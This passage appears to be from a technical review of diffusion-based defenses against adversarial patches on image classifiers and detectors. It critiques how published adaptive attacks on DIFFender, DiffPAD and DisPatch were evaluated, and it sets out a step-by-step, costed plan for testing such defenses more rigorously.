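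| | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the defense | BPDA with an unspecified substitute, straight-through estimator at thresholds | BPDA, apparently with the identity |
| Updates | 100 | 100 (500 in non-adaptive tests) |
| Noise samples per update | EOT, number not given | No EOT mentioned |
| Images | 512, all correctly classified beforehand | 512, all correctly classified beforehand |
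| Patch size | 5% of the image | Not given |
| Runs of the defense | Not given | Average of three rounds |
| Robust accuracy, AdvP | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Robust accuracy, LaVAN | 71.9% | 88.3% |

### What the attack on DIFFender differentiated

Kang and colleagues say they used EOT because the diffusion process is random, but they don't say how many samples they averaged. The extended paper by Wei and colleagues reports the same accuracies, so it almost certainly describes the same experiments, but its description of the attack no longer mentions EOT. If each update used a single sample, the attack ran the defense only 100 times per image, whereas Li and colleagues' attack on DiffPure ran that defense 4,000 times.

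It also matters which operations BPDA replaced. Most of DIFFender's protection comes from the mask, which depends on the difference between two predictions, d = |x̂₁ − x̂₂|. For a single value x, the chain rule gives

∂d/∂x = sign(x̂₁ − x̂₂) · (∂x̂₁/∂x − ∂x̂₂/∂x)

If the attacker uses the identity as the derivative of each prediction, the bracket becomes 1 − 1 = 0. A straight-through estimator passes the gradient through the threshold, but the gradient is then multiplied by this zero, so it gives the attacker no information about how the patch affects the mask.

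For example, suppose the two predictions are 0.7 and 0.3, so d is 0.4. Under the identity, raising the input by 0.1 raises both predictions by 0.1, so d stays at 0.4. The real network may change one prediction more than the other, and only its own derivative captures that difference.

The attack could therefore target the mask only if the researchers differentiated through the network calls in the localization stage. They must have had most of the code for this, because they tuned the localization prompt by gradient descent. Their description of the attack doesn't say whether they also used it for the patch pixels, so the 88.3% figure could come from a fairly serious attack on the mask or from one that ignored it.

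### Accuracy that rises under attack

The results for Swin-S, the transformer-based classifier, suggest that the attack did little to hide the patch. With DIFFender, Swin-S classifies 93.8% of clean images correctly and 94.5% of images under adaptive AdvP. The difference is only four images and could be chance. Even so, the attack did no better than leaving the original pixels in place, which an attacker who optimizes a separate patch for each image can always do.

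The effect is larger without restoration. When DIFFender sets the masked pixels to zero instead of repainting them, Swin-S has 88.7% accuracy on clean images and 92.2% under AdvP, which means 18 more images classified correctly under attack.

DIFFender's rescaling could explain this. On a clean image, it can cause the mask to cover part of the scene that has no patch, while a conspicuous patch keeps the rest of the scene below the threshold. If this explanation is right, the supposedly adaptive patches were still easy to find in most images.

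The pattern is weaker on other classifiers. On Inception-v3, AdvP lowers DIFFender's accuracy by 3.1 points, from 91.4% to 88.3%. On ResNet-50, the drop is 0.4 points, or two images.

Kang and colleagues also tested DIFFender on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, using prompts tuned on the other classifiers. The LaVAN attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 83.6% to 55.9%, but left ViT-B-16 with 85.2%. The ResNet-50 figure is 16 points below the 71.9% on Inception-v3. Kang and colleagues don't separately describe the attack for this experiment, and prompts tuned for ResNet-50 might have helped. Still, anyone quoting one number for DIFFender's robustness to 5% patches should also mention the 55.9%.

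### What is missing from the DiffPAD test

Fu and colleagues used a simpler attack. If the identity replaces the whole defense when the gradient is computed, the gradient contains no information about the mask. Replacing only the reconstruction with the identity doesn't help, because DiffPAD's difference map is the restored image minus the input, so its derivative is 1 − 1 = 0.

The adaptive attack also used only 100 updates, a fifth of the number Fu and colleagues gave their ordinary AdvP and LaVAN attacks. They probably chose 100 to match the DIFFender experiments, but an attacker who must fool both a classifier and a defense normally needs more updates than one who must fool only the classifier.

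More basically, the comparison doesn't show how strong Fu and colleagues' attack was. They took the baseline results from the DIFFender paper because, they say, DIFFender's code was not public. They apparently copied the undefended accuracies too, since these are identical to that paper's (0.0% under AdvP and 8.2% under LaVAN) even though Fu and colleagues drew their own 512 images.

A reader therefore can't check whether the version of AdvP used in the test reduces an undefended Inception-v3 to 0% accuracy on the test images. If it reduced accuracy only to 20%, some of DiffPAD's 90.0% would be due to a weaker attack. The missing patch size adds to this uncertainty.

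The test also lacks a comparison, on the same classifier, with non-adaptive patches, which are made without knowledge of DiffPAD. Fu and colleagues used ConvNeXt and Swin-V2 for non-adaptive attacks and Inception-v3 for adaptive ones. On Inception-v3, DiffPAD has 94.1% accuracy without an attack, so adaptive AdvP lowers accuracy by 4.1 points and adaptive LaVAN by 5.8. Non-adaptive patches might lower it as much or more.

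In the comparison where DiffPAD does well, JPEG compression and DiffPure have less than 20% accuracy. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because BPDA can approximate the gradients of global, subtle corrections more easily than those of drastic changes to a small region, such as those DiffPAD makes. If they are right, the comparison partly ranks defenses by how badly BPDA approximates their gradients, so DiffPAD's good result is weaker evidence of robustness.

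### Sampling error and the ranking

A test on 512 images has a sampling error even if the attack is perfect. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For DIFFender under AdvP this gives

√(0.883 × 0.117 / 512) ≈ 1.42 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for DIFFender's 88.3% extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, in each direction, from 85.5% to 91.1%. DiffPAD's 90.0% lies inside this interval. Since both figures have sampling errors, it is better to check their difference, which is 1.7 points with an uncertainty of ±3.8 points. The AdvP results therefore don't show that DiffPAD is more robust than DIFFender.

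The difference under LaVAN is 16.4 ± 4.8 points, which is far too large to be due to chance. Fu and colleagues attribute it to more exact localization. That is plausible, but DIFFender's attacker used a straight-through estimator and possibly averaged over noise, while DiffPAD's apparently did neither, so the gap could come from the defenses, the attacks or both. Running the same attack code against both defenses on the same images would settle the question.

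Fu and colleagues averaged over three rounds, which reduces the variation from the defense's random numbers. It doesn't remove the sampling error from the choice of images, because all three rounds presumably use the same 512 images.

Comparisons within the DIFFender paper are more precise because Kang and colleagues used a fixed set of images. Under AdvP on Inception-v3, SAC, the defense with a trained patch segmenter, scores 84.2%. DIFFender's lead of 4.1 points corresponds to 21 images. How convincing this is depends on how often exactly one of the two defenses fails. Let a be the number of images on which only SAC fails and b the number on which only DIFFender fails. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if roughly

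(a − b)² / (a + b) > 3.84

With a − b = 21, the lead is significant only if a + b is below about 115. SAC fails on 81 images and DIFFender on 60. If the failures were unrelated, both defenses would fail on about 9 of the same images, and a + b would be about 122, just above the limit. If they tend to fail on the same difficult images, which seems likely, the lead is significant. Publishing the result for each image would settle this.

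On Swin-S, DIFFender's lead over SAC is nine images under AdvP and seven under LaVAN. I would treat those as ties.

The physical tests have a less obvious sampling problem. Wei and colleagues printed patches from digital attacks and placed them on objects from ten ImageNet categories. With the objects facing the camera, Inception-v3 classified 28.9% of the frames correctly without a defense, 61.7% with Jedi and 80.9% with DIFFender. Each figure comes from 256 frames. If every frame were independent, the uncertainty for DIFFender would be ±4.8 points. But frames of the same object look alike, so their results tend to match. If there were ten objects and all frames of each object gave the same result, there would be only ten independent observations, and the uncertainty would be about ±24 points. The actual uncertainty is somewhere between these two figures. DIFFender clearly helped with these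 objects, but the test is much weaker evidence about objects in general.

None of these intervals accounts for a stronger attack. The interval from 85.5% to 91.1% estimates the result of repeating the same attack on other images. A better attack could lower the result to 40% or 5% without contradicting the interval.

### DiffPure at 10.5% and at 74.3%

DiffPure's accuracy under AdvP is 10.5% in the DIFFender paper and 74.3% in the DiffPAD paper. Kang and colleagues used an adaptive attack for the first figure, while Fu and colleagues used ready-made patches for the second. The table compares the two settings for every defense that appears in both. The Inception-v3 test used only images that the undefended classifier labels correctly, but the ConvNeXt test did not select images this way, so each attack result is best read alongside the accuracy without an attack.

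| Defense | Inception-v3, no attack | Inception-v3, adaptive AdvP | ConvNeXt, no attack | ConvNeXt, ready-made AdvP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.0% | 83.9% | 4.7% |
| JPEG compression | 48.8% | 0.4% | 77.3% | 74.9% |
| DiffPure | 65.2% | 10.5% | 76.4% | 74.3% |
| Jedi | 92.2% | 67.6% | 82.2% | 80.3% |
| SAC | 92.8% | 84.2% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| DiffPAD | 94.1% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 82.3% |

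DiffPure keeps 97% of its normal accuracy against ready-made patches but 16% against the adaptive attack. With JPEG compression as the defense, the figure falls from 97% to 1%. A non-adaptive test can therefore make almost any disturbance of the image look like a good defense.

The different classifiers probably explain some of the gap, since Inception-v3 performs much worse under JPEG compression even on clean images. But they can't easily explain all of it. When both classifiers are transformers, DiffPure still has 18.4% accuracy in the adaptive test (with Swin-S) and 75.7% in the non-adaptive test (with Swin-V2). The two groups may also have run DiffPure with different settings. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same classifier with the same version of DiffPure.

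BPDA breaks DiffPure on patches, but its success against DiffPure and JPEG compression is little evidence of how well it works against DIFFender or DiffPAD. DiffPure leaves a recognizable version of the patch in the image, so making the input patch more harmful usually makes the output patch more harmful too, and even a crude derivative points in a useful direction. This link between input and output disappears when a defense deletes the patch.

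### Adaptive attacks on DisPatch

Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about DisPatch and knows the detector's architecture and weights. The attacker can change the patch's size, shape and position, but can't modify the detector or the diffusion model. They consider a new attack designed to evade DisPatch and conclude that the defense remains strongly robust. How reliable this conclusion is depends on how the attacker handles the mask.

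DisPatch replaces a pixel when its regenerated colour differs a lot from the original, so an obvious adaptive attack adds a loss term to keep that difference small. Approximating the regeneration step by the identity when computing gradients is again useless for this term, because the derivatives of the regenerated and original colours cancel.

An attacker can improve the attack with little extra compute by holding the regenerated image fixed during each update. If a patch pixel is 0.9 and its regenerated value is 0.4, the attacker lowers the pixel towards 0.4, regenerates the image and repeats. This ignores how the patch influences its own regeneration, but it gives the attack a sensible direction.

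Computing the full gradient is also feasible. DisPatch uses five sampling steps in each of its two checkerboard runs, so the attacker has to differentiate through only about ten calls of the denoising network, plus the encoder and decoder. It would therefore be hard to justify attacking DisPatch with approximate gradients to save computation.

Even with correct gradients, an attack whose loss uses the average difference could fail to find a decoy that exploits the clustering step. In an example with 1,000 pixels, 900 are background with a difference of 0.08, 60 are patch pixels with a difference of 0.35, and 40 are decoy patch pixels with a difference of 1.2. K-means puts the 40 decoys in one group and everything else in the other. The group averages are 1.2 and about 0.10, so the dividing line is at 0.65, and DisPatch leaves 60% of the patch in place.

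If the attacker removed the conspicuous pixels, k-means would separate the 60 remaining patch pixels from the background and replace them. The conspicuous pixels therefore act as a decoy that protects the rest of the patch, but a loss that penalizes the average difference would push the attacker to remove them. The 60 remaining pixels must also still fool the detector, and only an experiment can show whether they do. A convincing adaptive test of DisPatch should therefore try at least one attack on the clustering and one that makes the whole patch easy to regenerate.

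Natural-looking patches may be a good starting point for such an attack. Without adaptation, they lower the mean average precision of YOLOv3 with DisPatch from 0.934 on clean images to 0.840. Conspicuous printed-style patches lower it only to 0.903, even though they harm the undefended detector more.

### An independent benchmark for object detectors

Developers have little incentive to break their own defenses, so independent tests are especially useful. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defenses, including DIFFender, on 11 detectors. They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods and applied them to photographs of people and everyday scenes, which gave 94,000 images. The attacks had full access to the detectors but, in the main comparison, did not take the defenses into account.

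The table shows average precision for detecting people, on a scale from 0 to 100. The T-SEA attack uses conspicuous patches, while GNAP makes natural-looking ones. The overlap columns give the intersection over union, calculated on the pooled pixels from all images.

| Defense | Average over detectors | Change under T-SEA | Change under GNAP | Overlap, T-SEA | Overlap, GNAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
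| None | 30.7 | – | – | – | – |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | +11.0 | −6.0 | 8.4% | 13.8% |
| SAC | 60.9 | +12.2 | 0.0 | 21.2% | 0.1% |
| NAPGuard (patch detector) | 75.9 | +42.6 | +7.8 | 77.2% | 10.6% |
| PAD | 76.1 | +37.0 | +9.7 | 23.9% | 25.5% |
| NutNet | 76.5 | +31.5 | +7.0 | 18.1% | 38.9% |

DIFFender has the lowest average of the nine empirical defenses, although it had the best robust accuracy in its developers' tests. Under GNAP, it makes detection worse than no defense, lowering average precision on the detector YOLOv7 from 65.1 to 56.5.

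The overlap of 8% to 14% is direct evidence of how well DIFFender locates patches, which the DIFFender papers do not provide. Overlap can be low because the mask misses the patch or because it covers too much else. Zheng and colleagues compare two ways of averaging the overlap and find a pattern for DIFFender that they associate with background wrongly marked as patch. A mask that covers parts of a person could also explain the losses under GNAP and on YOLOv7.

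These results show that DIFFender's 88.3% on ImageNet is a poor guide to its performance on a different task. They don't directly contradict the classification tests, though. A patch on a person in a detection image can be much smaller than 5% of the image, and DIFFender's developers tuned its prompts on classification images with larger patches. How Zheng and colleagues adapted it to detectors may also have affected the results.

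### Randomness or a weak attack?

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on DIFFender and on NutNet, which finds patches with an autoencoder. They plot the scores in a chart and leave the details of the attacks to an appendix. They conclude that DIFFender is less susceptible than NutNet because the diffusion model's randomness makes adaptive attacks harder to train.

One problem with this comparison is that DIFFender starts with a smaller gain. Against the non-adaptive patches, it raises average precision by about 25 points over no defense, whereas NutNet raises it by 46. If an adaptive attack removed half of each gain, average precision would fall by about 13 points with DIFFender and 23 with NutNet. DIFFender would look more resistant even though both had lost the same share of their protection.

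The explanation is also ambiguous. Randomness that makes an attack harder to train may provide real protection, but it can just as easily hide that the attacker averaged over too few samples. Zheng and colleagues give a similar explanation for PAD, saying that its large segmentation model makes the gradients difficult to optimize, but this could just as well be gradient masking.

DIFFender differs from NutNet in more than its randomness. It also uses a larger network, compares predictions in a compressed latent space and applies several steps of mask processing. Any of these could weaken an attack that uses approximate gradients. Isolating the effect of randomness requires comparing versions of DIFFender that differ only in randomness.

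The simplest way is to run the fixed-noise check from the previous section, then repeat the attack with fresh noise and an increasing number of samples. Suppose that average precision under the original attack is 50 and falls to 35 when the attacker knows the noise. There are then two main possibilities:

- If precision with fresh noise falls from 50 to 38 when the attacker averages over 40 samples instead of one, most of the apparent protection came from a weak attack.
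- If it stays near 50 even with several hundred samples, the randomness probably does protect the detector, at least against this kind of attack.

If precision had stayed at 50 even with known noise, randomness couldn't be the main explanation.

Dutta and Zhang's invisible patches make the weak-attack explanation more plausible, because they evaded DIFFender almost every time without averaging over DIFFender's noise. Those patches were large and the task was classification, so the result doesn't transfer directly to detectors. Still, an adaptive attack with good gradients should be able to find such patches on its own.

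## Planning and costing a full test

Most developers now test their defenses with adaptive attacks, but the attacks are often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defenses published at leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which included an adaptive evaluation. They needed no new techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The BPDA attack on DiffPAD looks like an example.

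### What carries over from purification

Much of the advice in the last few sections comes from attacks on DiffPure and similar purifiers. The same methods apply to diffusion-based patch defenses and to any other defense that contains a long random computation: differentiating through the real denoising chain, averaging over enough noise, and deciding in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure.

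Accuracy figures for purifiers don't carry over to patch defenses. A purifier keeps some trace of every pixel, so the attacker always has some influence on the output, but can only alter the image slightly. A patch attacker can change the pixels in one region without limit, and the defense tries to remove that region. If the mask covers the patch, the attacker has almost no influence left, but if it misses, the classifier is effectively undefended. DiffPure's majority-vote score of 39% on CIFAR-10 is therefore little help in predicting whether DIFFender would score 5% or 85%.

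Attack settings need checking too. Twenty noise samples were enough against DiffPure, but an attack on a patch defense may need more if the defense's mask rarely misses the patch. A step size of 2/255 is common when each pixel can change by at most 8/255, but a patch attacker may need to move a pixel across its whole range, and 100 such steps cover only 78% of it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a detailed checklist for testing defenses but warns that completing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The eight steps below adapt their advice to diffusion-based patch defenses, and a tester will have to adjust them for each defense.

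### Step 1: Fix the patch and the attacker's knowledge

A threat model states the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For a patch attack, the capabilities are the number of patches and the area, shape and position of each. One square patch covering 5% of the image at a random position is a sensible main setting because it allows comparison with the DIFFender results. Tests at 1% and 10% show how much the result depends on patch size.

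Carlini and colleagues count an attack as a break only if it stays within the limits that the developers set for their defense. Fu and colleagues assume a single patch that fits inside a square. Evading DiffPAD with two separate patches would show that the defense has limited practical use, but it wouldn't refute their claim. A tester should report such results separately.

The attacker should know everything about the defense except secrets that the defender can easily replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. Fresh noise for each image meets both conditions. A fixed random seed is a poor secret because an attacker can keep querying the same defense. DIFFender's tuned prompts are part of the model, so the attacker should have them.

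A robustness claim is testable only if an experiment could contradict it. "Robust to patches", with no size given, is too vague to test. It also helps to run the defense on images with a plain grey square in place of the patch. The errors on these images show how much damage comes from hiding part of the object, and an optimized patch should cause clearly more errors than the square does.

### Step 2: Reproduce clean accuracy and mask quality

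Before attacking a defense, the tester should check that it works as published. On 512 images that Inception-v3 classifies correctly, DIFFender should score close to 91.4%. With a different random sample of 512 images, a gap of up to about 3.4 points could be chance. DiffPAD's masks should overlap with AdvP and LaVAN patches by 80% to 87%. If a reimplementation falls well short of these numbers, the tester can't conclude from a successful attack on it that the original is vulnerable.

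Reimplementing a defense can take longer than all the other steps. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who analyzed the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long reimplementing them as attacking them. A plan that includes rebuilding DiffPAD from the paper should allow for a similar ratio.

There are two common ways to average mask overlap. Zheng and colleagues define them using the number of correctly marked pixels (TP), wrongly marked pixels (FP) and missed patch pixels (FN) in each image n:

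pooled overlap = Σₙ TPₙ / Σₙ (TPₙ + FPₙ + FNₙ)

per-image overlap = (1/N) Σₙ TPₙ / (TPₙ + FPₙ + FNₙ)

Suppose the mask gets 90 out of 100 pixels right on an image with a large patch, but only 1 out of 10 on an image with a small one. Pooling the pixels gives an overlap of 83%, while averaging the two images' scores gives 50%. Pooling can hide failures on small patches, so the per-image average is more useful here.

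A good overlap score does not guarantee good accuracy. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet had the lowest attack success rate despite only average localization. Larger patches were easier to locate but left the detectors less accurate. A tester should therefore record the overlap, the share of the patch left exposed, and the final accuracy for every image.

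### Step 3: Attack localization alone

Tramèr and colleagues found that complex defenses often depend on one or two components, and that attacking only those gives a simpler and stronger attack. In DIFFender and DiffPAD, the obvious component to target is the mask.

The easiest test to begin with uses one image, fixed noise and a loss that measures only how strongly the localization stage responds to the patch. Once this works, the tester adds the classifier's loss, then replaces the fixed noise with fresh noise and gradually increases the number of samples. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same order for any randomized defense.

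The loss also has to be consistent, meaning a better value must correspond to a stronger attack. Suppose a patch spans four cells and the defense masks any cell with a difference above 0.5. Patch A has a difference of 0.45 in every cell, while Patch B has 0.05 in three cells and 0.90 in the fourth.

| Loss to minimize | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Total amount above the threshold | 0.00 | 0.40 |
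| Masked cells | 0 | 1 |

The average difference ranks patch B above patch A, although only patch A evades the mask completely, so even a perfect optimizer using that loss would produce the wrong patch. The second loss correctly ranks patch A higher.

There are three signs of trouble at this stage:

- The attack fails even when the noise is fixed.
- The attack starts from the original image pixels and ends with a worse loss than it started with.
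- A search without gradients finds patches that the gradient attack missed. Such searches cope badly with random defenses, so this comparison should also use fixed noise.

### Step 4: Attack the whole pipeline

Next, the attacker differentiates through localization, restoration and the classifier together. The patches from step 3 are good starting points. Tramèr and colleagues advise keeping the attack close to plain gradient descent and adding complexity only when a simpler version fails, because simple attacks are easier to diagnose.

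The tester should first check that the attack code works on deliberately weakened versions of the defense. If the localization threshold is so high that the mask stays empty, the attack should do as well as it does on the undefended classifier. For AdvP on Inception-v3, that means reducing accuracy to about 0%. The tester can then restore the normal threshold but fill the masked area with grey, and finally have the diffusion model repaint it instead. If the attack stops working after one of these changes, the tester can look for the problem in the step that changed.

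Both targeted and untargeted attacks are worth trying. Tramèr and colleagues found that targeted attacks are sometimes easier to formulate, although untargeted ones should be easier in theory. They also had success with feature matching, in which the attacker picks an image of another class and tries to reproduce the classifier's internal activations for it. This gives the optimizer a more detailed goal than a single label.

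If the attack on localization fools the defense on some image and the full attack doesn't, something is wrong with the full attack. It has access to the same information and can start from the successful patch, so it should never do worse.

### Step 5: Try patches from the undefended model

A transfer attack optimizes a patch on one model and uses it on another. The natural source model here is the same classifier without its defense. Carlini and colleagues recommend patches that make the source model misclassify with high confidence, and suggest optimizing on several models at once. A transfer attack needs no gradients through the diffusion model, so it takes very little compute and can run alongside the earlier steps.

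The choice of patch can greatly change the result. Swin-V2 with DiffPAD scored 82.1% with Fu and colleagues' ready-made AdvP patches and 81.7% without them, so the patches did no measurable harm. Dutta and Zhang's invisible patches, also ready-made, almost always succeeded against DiffPAD. A transfer test should therefore include both low-contrast and conspicuous patches.

If transferred patches often succeed where the adaptive attack fails, the adaptive attack is too weak. The DIFFender results give some reason to suspect this. Without a defense, AdvP is much stronger than the RHDE sticker attack. With DIFFender, the order reverses. Wei and colleagues report 88.3% accuracy under adaptive AdvP and 53.5% under RHDE, which isn't adapted to the defense. The comparison isn't exact, because RHDE can vary the sticker's position. But AdvP can use any pixel values, and a good adaptive version should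 have found a less conspicuous patch.

### Step 6: Increase the effort until results stop changing

The tester now doubles the number of iterations and the number of noise samples, first separately and then together. If accuracy drops, the attack had not converged. Carlini and colleagues note that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Attacks that use small perturbations usually converge within that range, although one needed a million iterations. Random starting points can also help, and earlier work found that using at least ten was effective.

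A convergence check can use a subset of the images that survived the attack. If none of 64 survivors fail after doubling, the share of all survivors that would fail is probably below 3/64, or about 5%.

Varying the patch size is another way to check the attack. A 5% patch can reproduce a 1% patch by leaving the extra pixels unchanged, so a larger patch should never make the attack less successful. In Wei and colleagues' size test, however, DIFFender's accuracy rises by 2.2 points as the patch grows from 0.5% to 5% of the image. That rise is only about 11 images and could be chance, but the attack should have become much stronger, because the undefended classifier's accuracy falls to 0% over the same range.

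DIFFender may find 5% patches more easily than smaller ones because its prompts were tuned on 5% patches, but that does not explain why an adaptive attacker with a 5% budget would not use a smaller patch.

### Step 7: Score with fresh noise

Once the patches are final, the tester runs the defense on them again with new random numbers and applies the single-run, worst-of-N or majority-vote rule chosen at the start. If a patch caused errors in 19 of 20 runs during the attack but only 11 of 20 in the new runs, the attacker probably selected it after a lucky batch of runs.

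Athalye and colleagues recommend that testers who run several attacks use the best attack for each image instead of the best attack on average. Suppose one attack leaves 60% accuracy and another leaves 55%. If they succeed on mostly different images, the share of images that survive both could be as low as 15%, and reporting 55% would greatly overstate the robustness. For a randomized defense, the tester should pick the best patch for each image using one set of runs and score it on another.

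### Step 8: Report every setting

The report should include the patch's size, shape and position, the loss, the step size, the numbers of iterations, restarts and noise samples, and the scoring rule. For these defenses, it should also give the number of denoising steps, the mask thresholds and how the attack differentiates each component. Results for each image let others combine attacks and compare defenses properly.

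Carlini and colleagues also ask for the code and the exact model used in the test, ideally with a single command that runs the full defense on an image. This step has failed if another group can't rerun the test from what the tester published.

A report applies only to the version of the defense that the tester attacked. If the developers respond by changing a threshold, the old patches no longer count as an adaptive attack, and the tester has to adapt them to the new version.

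### What the attacks cost

A test with 512 images, 100 iterations and 20 noise samples per iteration runs the defense

512 × 100 × 20 = 1,024,000 times

The compute needed for each run depends mainly on the number of network calls. DIFFender's localization takes six calls. The papers don't specify the number of restoration steps, so the estimate below assumes 100 calls for restoration. That would be enough for 50 steps with two calls each, since Stable Diffusion is often run both with and without the prompt at every step.

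It also assumes that one call takes 50 milliseconds and that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. Computing a gradient then takes three times as long as running the defense, or four times as long with checkpointing, which the longer chains need.

| Target | Network calls | Overhead | Time per run | Total GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFFender, localization | 6 | 3× | 0.9 s | 11 |
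| DIFFender, full pipeline | 106 | 4× | 21.2 s | 251 |
| DiffPAD, localization | 20 | 4× | 4.0 s | 47 |
| DiffPAD, full pipeline | 40 | 4× | 8.0 s | 95 |

Attacking the full DIFFender pipeline would take eight GPUs about a month. Attacking only its localization stage would take less than a twentieth of that compute. For DiffPAD, attacking only localization would still take half the compute of a full attack, because that stage includes a long chain of diffusion steps.

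These totals leave out the classifier, the image encoder and decoder, and any failed attempts. They are also proportional to the assumed 50 milliseconds per call, which is only a rough guess. At 60 milliseconds, the full DiffPAD attack would take about 114 GPU-days instead of 95.

Where code is available, as it is for DIFFender, the tester should replace these assumptions with real values. The most important are the number of restoration steps, whether each step evaluates the network twice, and the time for a forward and backward pass with a full batch of images. If DIFFender's restoration takes 50 calls instead of 100, the compute needed for the full attack falls from 251 to 133 GPU-days.

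The compute needed for a full test helps explain why developers choose weaker ones. BPDA with the identity and one noise sample needs only 51,200 forward runs of DIFFender, which would take about three GPU-days. Lee and Kim, by contrast, used 200 iterations against purifiers and repeated their experiments five times. With those settings, the full attack on DIFFender would take ten times as long, about 2,500 GPU-days.

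### Reducing the cost

A pilot with 64 images, 50 iterations and 10 noise samples needs 32,000 runs, 1/32 as many as the full test. With DIFFender on one GPU, this takes about eight hours for localization alone and about eight days for the full pipeline. If half of the pilot images survive the attack, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 38% to 62%. That is enough to contradict a claim of 88%, but too imprecise to rank defenses.

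You can save more compute by attacking the full pipeline only on images where the attack on localization doesn't defeat the defense. If that attack succeeds on 70% of the 512 images, 154 remain, and the full attack takes about 76 GPU-days instead of 251.

Early stopping reduces the compute further. Kassis and colleagues report that their attack on DiffPure ran up to 41 times faster when they processed noise samples in parallel and stopped as soon as it succeeded. The gain will be smaller for a patch defense if the attack fails on many images. Suppose the attack succeeds on half of the 154 images after an average of 30 iterations and runs all 100 iterations on the rest. The overall average is then 65 iterations, which reduces the compute to 49 GPU-days.

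Checking for success takes almost no extra compute because the 20 runs used for the gradient also produce 20 labels. When most of the labels are wrong, the attacker can confirm the result on new runs and move on to the next image. Stopping after a single wrong label would save more time, but many of the resulting patches would fail the final test unless its scoring rule counts a single error as a success.

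Finally, the attacker can use a shorter restoration chain for the gradients. Using 20 calls instead of 100 reduces the 49 GPU-days to 12. The pilot can test whether this is safe by comparing the shorter chain with the real one on the same images.

Together, these savings give the following plan for DIFFender:

| Part of the test | Images | Iterations | Noise samples | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
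| Pilot, localization | 64 | 50 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Pilot, full pipeline | 64 | 50 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Main attack on localization | 512 | 100 | 20 | 10.7 |
| Full pipeline on survivors, short chain | 154 | 65 on average | 20 | 12.0 |
| Doubled iterations, localization | 64 | 200 | 20 | 2.7 |
| Doubled noise samples, short chain | 16 | 100 | 40 | 3.9 |
| Final score, real defense | 512 | – | 20 runs | 0.6 |
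| **Total** | | | | **38** |

This would take about five days on eight GPUs and cost around $1,800 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, compared with $12,000 for the full attack without any savings. The number of survivors is the most uncertain part of the estimate. If the attack on localization fails on nearly every image, the fourth row alone rises to about 40 GPU-days.

Refuting a robustness claim therefore takes much less work than supporting one. If the eight-hour pilot on localization reduces DIFFender's accuracy from 88% to 40%, the tester can stop and publish the result. If accuracy stays at 88%, the attack may be too weak, and the tester still needs to run the rest of the plan.
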